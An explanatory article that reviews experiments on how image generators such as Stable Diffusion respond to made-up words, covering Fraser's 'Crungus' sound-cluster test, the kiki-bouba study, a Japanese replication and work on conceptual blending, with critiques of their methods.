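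Fraser proposed that "Crungus" produces consistent pictures because it contains phonesthemes, sound clusters that recur in words with related meanings. In English, for example, "gl" appears in "glow", "gleam" and "glitter", which relate to light, and "sn" appears in "snout", "sniff" and "sneeze", which relate to the nose. On this account, "Crungus" combines the "cr" of "crash" and "crush", the "ung" of "fungus" and "dungeon", and the "us" of Latin species names. If Fraser is right, other words built from such clusters should also produce consistent pictures.

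### A test with 354 words

Fraser built 200 words by joining a beginning such as "cr", a middle such as "ung" and an ending such as "us" or "oid", and removed any that were in an English dictionary. For comparison, Fraser included 100 random but pronounceable words, such as "diwoz", and 50 unpronounceable strings of consonants, such as "nkblq". A small fourth group contained "goblin", "fungus", "mushroom" and "crungus".

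Each word went into the prompt "a" followed by the word, and Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator from 2022, made 16 pictures of it. That gave 354 × 16 = 5,664 pictures. Fraser used CLIP to turn each picture into a vector and found its nearest neighbour, the most similar picture among all the others. The measure of consistency, Purity@1, is the share of a word's pictures whose nearest neighbour came from the same word:

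Purity@1 = (pictures whose nearest neighbour has the same prompt) / 16

A word's score is the fraction of its pictures that are closest to another picture of the same word. A word with six such pictures out of 16 scores 6/16, or 0.375, and a perfect score is 1.

| Group | Words | Mean Purity@1 | Median | Perfect scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built from sound clusters | 200 | 0.371 | 0.3125 | 7 |
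| Random, pronounceable | 100 | 0.209 | 0.0625 | 2 |
| Unpronounceable | 50 | 0.141 | 0 | 1 |
| Known words | 4 | 0.672 | 0.6875 | 1 |

The gap between the first two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.00001), though the groups overlap a good deal. The gap between pronounceable and unpronounceable strings could easily be due to chance (p = 0.158). Fraser concluded that a word's sound clusters, rather than its pronounceability, make its pictures consistent.

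The experiment comes from a single-author preprint and covers one old model. But unlike the first reports on DALL-E 2, it includes a fixed number of pictures per word, random strings for comparison, and results for the failures as well as the successes.

### Why clustering is weak evidence of meaning

If the prompt had no effect on the pictures, every other picture would be equally likely to be a given picture's nearest neighbour. Each picture has 5,663 possible neighbours, and 15 of them come from the same word. The expected score would be

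15 / 5,663 ≈ 0.0026, or about 0.3%

The unpronounceable strings averaged 14.1%, more than 50 times as much. Strings like "nkblq" are unlikely to mean anything, so such a high score can't be taken as a sign of meaning.

Bach's argument about the DALL-E 2 birds can explain this. A nonsense prompt gives the generator the same vectors every time, so if those vectors happen to steer it towards, say, old posters, it will keep drawing them.

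However, the median for the unpronounceable strings is 0, so more than half of them showed no clustering by this measure, with no picture whose nearest neighbour came from the same string. The rest must have clustered a lot, averaging at least 0.29, to produce the group's mean.

A score of 0 doesn't show that a string had no effect, either, because Purity@1 measures whether a word's pictures are both alike and different from other words' pictures. A string could produce posters every time and still score 0 if many other strings produced posters too. Fraser also used the same 16 sets of starting noise for every word. Pictures that start from the same noise often share a layout, so one word's picture may closely resemble another's.

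The known words make the distinction between consistency and meaning even clearer, because some of them scored lower than a nonsense string. "Mushroom" and the consonant string "wtxmtb" both got a perfect score of 1, but "goblin", "fungus" and "crungus" did not. The group's mean and median imply that one of those three scored only 0.3125.

Fraser attributed the "wtxmtb" result to coincidence, arguing that a 2% rate would produce one such hit among 50 strings. This argument is circular because the 2% comes from that same hit, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 11%. But if 2% is roughly right, coincidence alone would also produce about four perfect scores among the 200 words built from sound clusters. There were seven, and Fraser later disqualified four of them.

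### Sound clusters or ordinary words?

Fraser disqualified words with perfect scores if they contained an existing word or name. This ruled out both perfect scorers in the random group. "Gopis" are the milkmaids of Hindu tradition, whom artists have often painted, and "Coxen" is part of the name of an Australian parrot. It is evidently hard to invent a short, pronounceable word that nobody has used.

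These are the seven perfect scorers built from sound clusters.

| Word | What the pictures showed | Familiar part | Disqualified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drudgea" | News and media | "Drudge", as in the Drudge Report, a news site | Yes |
| "crashor" | Not described | "crash" | Yes |
| "skogum" | Forests | "skog", Swedish for "forest" | Yes |
| "groomus" | Weddings and grooming | "groom" | Yes |
| "crashax" | Off-road vehicles | "crash" | No |
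| "broomix" | A cartoon character in the style of Asterix | "broom" | No |
| "snudgeoid" | Humanoid robots | "-oid", as in "android" | No |

The last column is inconsistent. Fraser excluded "crashor" because "crash" is an English word, but "crashax" begins with the same word. "Broomix" contains "broom", just as "groomus" contains "groom". Under the rule Fraser applied to the other words, only "snudgeoid" would remain, and it produces robots at least partly because English speakers already use its ending for them.

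This problem may affect the whole group. The ten beginnings and ten middles make 100 combinations, at least 20 of which are everyday English words, such as "sloth", "skunk" and "gloom". The dictionary check removed a candidate only if the entire string was a word, so a string like "skunkoid" could have passed. Five of the seven perfect scorers begin with an ordinary English word. If only about a fifth of the 200 words did, we would expect one or two of the seven to do so.

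Real words inside the nonsense could therefore explain much of the gap between 0.371 and 0.209. A simple check would be to compare the candidates in Fraser's data that contain a real word with those that share the same beginning but don't contain one. If the second group still clearly outscored random words, that would be much better evidence for sound clusters.

The groups could also differ in how they are tokenized. CLIP's tokenizer may well split "crashax" into "crash" and a short remainder, whereas "diwoz" probably becomes a few fragments with no strong associations. Fraser expected the tokenizer to have some effect but did not report how it split any of the words, and did not match the groups by the number of tokens or how common those tokens are.

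The scores for individual parts are inconclusive. Words beginning with "cr" had the highest average (0.473), and those beginning with "gl" had the lowest (0.273). Fraser called "-ix" arguably the strongest cluster in the data because "broomix" looked so much like an Asterix character, yet words with that ending had the lowest average of the eight endings (0.295). Both could be true if all "-ix" words produced similar cartoons, because a picture's nearest neighbour would then often come from a different "-ix" word. In that case, the effect the measure was meant to detect would lower the scores.

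The explanations also came after the pictures. Fraser traced the vehicles in the "crashax" pictures to ideas of impact, sudden action and tools, which would have explained axes, weapons or wrecked cars equally well.

### Predicting shapes from letters

Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2023), in *Kiki or Bouba?*, avoided this weakness by predicting what the pictures would show. They used a well-known finding from psychology. When people are shown a spiky shape and a round one and asked which is "kiki" and which is "bouba", the great majority call the spiky one "kiki". Such links between sound and meaning are called sound symbolism.

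They sorted letters by whether people find their sounds sharp or round. The sharp set has the consonants p, t, k, s, h and x and the vowels e and i. The round set has the consonants b, d, g, m, n and l and the vowels o and u. Both sets also use the vowel a, so each gives 6 × 3 = 18 syllables. Every word has three syllables, and the third repeats the first, as in "kitaki" and "bodubo", so there are 18 × 18 = 324 words of each kind.

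Stable Diffusion 2 drew 50 pictures for each word, in response to a request for a 3D rendering of an object with that shape. Alper and Averbuch-Elor then used CLIP to measure how sharp or round the pictures were. They took ten adjectives such as "spiky" and "jagged" and ten such as "round" and "plump", and subtracted the sum of the round vectors from the sum of the sharp ones:

a = Σ sharp adjectives − Σ round adjectives

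score = (v · a) / (‖v‖ ‖a‖)

Here v is the average vector of a word's pictures. A higher score means that the pictures lie further towards the sharp end.

A randomly chosen sharp word scored higher than a randomly chosen round word 74% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if letters had no influence. "Kiki" ranked 80 percentile points above "bouba". Consistency alone can't explain this result, because there is no particular reason that a word that always produced old posters would come out sharp or round.

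People could partly see the difference too. They matched two pictures to the words "kiki" and "bouba" correctly 73% of the time, and to random pairs of sharp and round words 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A statistical model that adjusted for differences between people and between questions estimated success rates of 89% and 78%, but the raw 55% suggests that most of the individual pictures were not obviously sharp or round.

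Alper and Averbuch-Elor also checked whether the model could have learned the kiki-bouba effect from descriptions of the experiment in its training data. They found that the effect was poorly represented in LAION, the collection of captioned pictures used to train the model, and that prompts about the experiment did not produce coherent pictures.

### Sound or spelling?

Image generators receive only written tokens, so they can't learn from sound directly, but they may learn to link letters with shapes from the spelling of English words. "Spiky" and "prickly" contain many of the sharp letters, and a model may represent a word like "kitaki" similarly because of its spelling. Alper and Averbuch-Elor say their results don't show whether the models have memorised links between letters and shapes or learned something deeper about sounds. They also found that made-up words similar to real ones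 could produce images of the objects the real words refer to.

A failed replication in Japanese supports the spelling explanation. Japanese speakers show the effect more strongly than speakers of 25 other languages, but Iida and Funakura did not find it when they repeated the experiment with Japanese models (discussed in Kouwenhoven, Shahrasbi and Verhoef, 2025, *Cross-modal Associations in Vision and Language Models*). The letter p counts as sharp in the English experiment, but several Japanese words for round things begin with it, such as "pocha-pocha" (chubby) and "puku-puku" (puffing up). A model that had learned the vocabulary of each language would give different results in Japanese and English.

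Kouwenhoven and colleagues then tested two versions of CLIP in a way closer to the human experiments. They used pairs of shapes that differed only in whether curves or straight lines connected the same points. For each shape, they recorded the label to which CLIP gave the highest probability. A pair counted as correct only if the round shape got a round label and the jagged shape got a sharp one. Scoring by pair matters because one of the models was biased toward round shapes, and a model with a fixed bias can get half of the shapes right when they are scored individually.

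Both models matched real English adjectives to the shapes better than chance, but did no better than chance on the made-up words. This doesn't refute the earlier result, since matching an abstract outline is a different task from drawing an object. A word like "kitaki" may lie slightly closer to "spiky" than "bodubo" does. That difference could be enough to shift the average of many pictures but too small to decide between two outlines. If so, the models have learned something about how English words are spelled but nothing about how sounds relate to shapes.

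### Other text encoders

Fraser did not test whether the sound-cluster effect occurs with text encoders other than CLIP, such as T5, a language model that learned from text alone. The kiki-bouba experiment gives some idea, because Alper and Averbuch-Elor repeated it in an appendix with three more generators, including DeepFloyd-IF, which uses T5.

| Generator | Sharp word scores higher than round word | Pictures per word |
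|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 74% | 50 |
| DeepFloyd-IF | 63% | 1 |
| GALIP | 62% | 1 |
| Kandinsky | 59% | 1 |

The effect is weaker in DeepFloyd-IF than in Stable Diffusion, but the comparison is unfair because the DeepFloyd-IF result uses one picture per word, while the Stable Diffusion result uses the average of 50. A single picture is a much noisier measure, and noise brings the result closer to 50%. DeepFloyd-IF has the highest figure among the three generators with one picture per word. The influence of spelling on pictures therefore doesn't seem to require CLIP's text encoder or its tokenizer's way of splitting words.

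GALIP learned from a different collection of captioned pictures, so LAION can't be the only source of the effect. Alper and Averbuch-Elor also tested four models trained only on text. The two larger ones showed some of the same associations, while the two smaller ones scored close to chance on most measures.

These results concern a weak tendency across hundreds of words, so they don't show that a specific string such as "Apoploe vesrreaitais" or "farpapmaripterling" would produce the same subject in a generator with a different encoder. The mushrooms in DALL-E mini suggest that it might not.

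### One concept or two

A made-up word can resemble two real words at once. An image generator might then draw only what one of them means, draw one meaning in some pictures and the other in the rest, or combine both in a single picture. In *Investigating Conceptual Blending of a Diffusion Model for Improving Nonword-to-Image Generation*, Matsuhira, Kastner and colleagues (2024) measured how often each happens.

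They first left made-up words aside and mixed the vectors of two real nouns, A and B:

e = r e_A + (1 − r) e_B

At r = 0.5, the result lies halfway between the nouns. Stable Diffusion made ten pictures from each mixture, and a CLIP-based detector judged whether each picture showed A, B or both. Matsuhira and colleagues called a result blended if at least two pictures showed both. They called it mixed if at least two pictures showed A and at least two showed B, even if these were the same pictures, so every blended result is also mixed.

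At the halfway point, 62% of the pairs gave blended results. In another 24%, the generator alternated between the two nouns without blending them, and in the remaining 14% it didn't show both often enough to count. How the nouns combined depended on what they were. "Calf" and "cave" gave a calf in a cave, while "armour" and "spider" gave an armoured spider.

Two pictures out of ten is a lenient threshold. When Matsuhira and colleagues required five, only 30% of the halfway mixtures counted as blended. The detector also makes mistakes. When a noun contributed only a tenth of the mixture, the detector still found it in at least two of the ten pictures in 15% to 27% of cases. Some of those may be false alarms, and counting how often the detector reports unrelated nouns would help show how many.

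For the second experiment, they used 242 made-up English words, such as "broin", which sounds like "brain" and "bone", and "blour", which sounds like "flower" and "flour". Since a made-up word has no correct pair of nouns, they took the two nouns nearest to its vector. The results depended on how they converted each word's vector into the form that Stable Diffusion needs. The newer method describes the vector as a mixture of the real words nearest to it.

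| Input | Blended | Mixed, including blended |
|---|---|---|
| Two real nouns, halfway | 62.1% | 86.2% |
| Two real nouns, all proportions | 38.9% | 47.1% |
| Made-up words, older conversion | 66.9% | 78.9% |
| Made-up words, new conversion with 200 neighbours | 62.4% | 76.0% |
| Made-up words, new conversion with 1,000 neighbours | 70.7% | 78.9% |

The highest rate of blending, 70.7%, is probably an overestimate. It came from the version with 1,000 neighbours, which produced very abstract pictures, and Matsuhira and colleagues warn that their detector tends to detect concepts that aren't clearly present in such pictures. The version with 200 neighbours produced better pictures and a blending rate close to that for two real nouns.

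This could explain strings with unreliable effects, such as the DALL-E 2 string that produced bugs only about half the time. If its vector lay between those of several animals, we would expect the images to alternate between them.

But for this experiment, Matsuhira and colleagues replaced CLIP's ordinary text encoder with one they had trained to read pronunciations and to place each new word near real words that sound like it. From 270 made-up words, they kept only those that lay roughly halfway between two nouns, where blending is most likely. The experiment therefore shows what Stable Diffusion does with a vector between two concepts, not how often an ordinary nonsense prompt produces such a vector. Running the same 270 words through the normal encoder would show how many it places between nouns such as "brain" and "bone".
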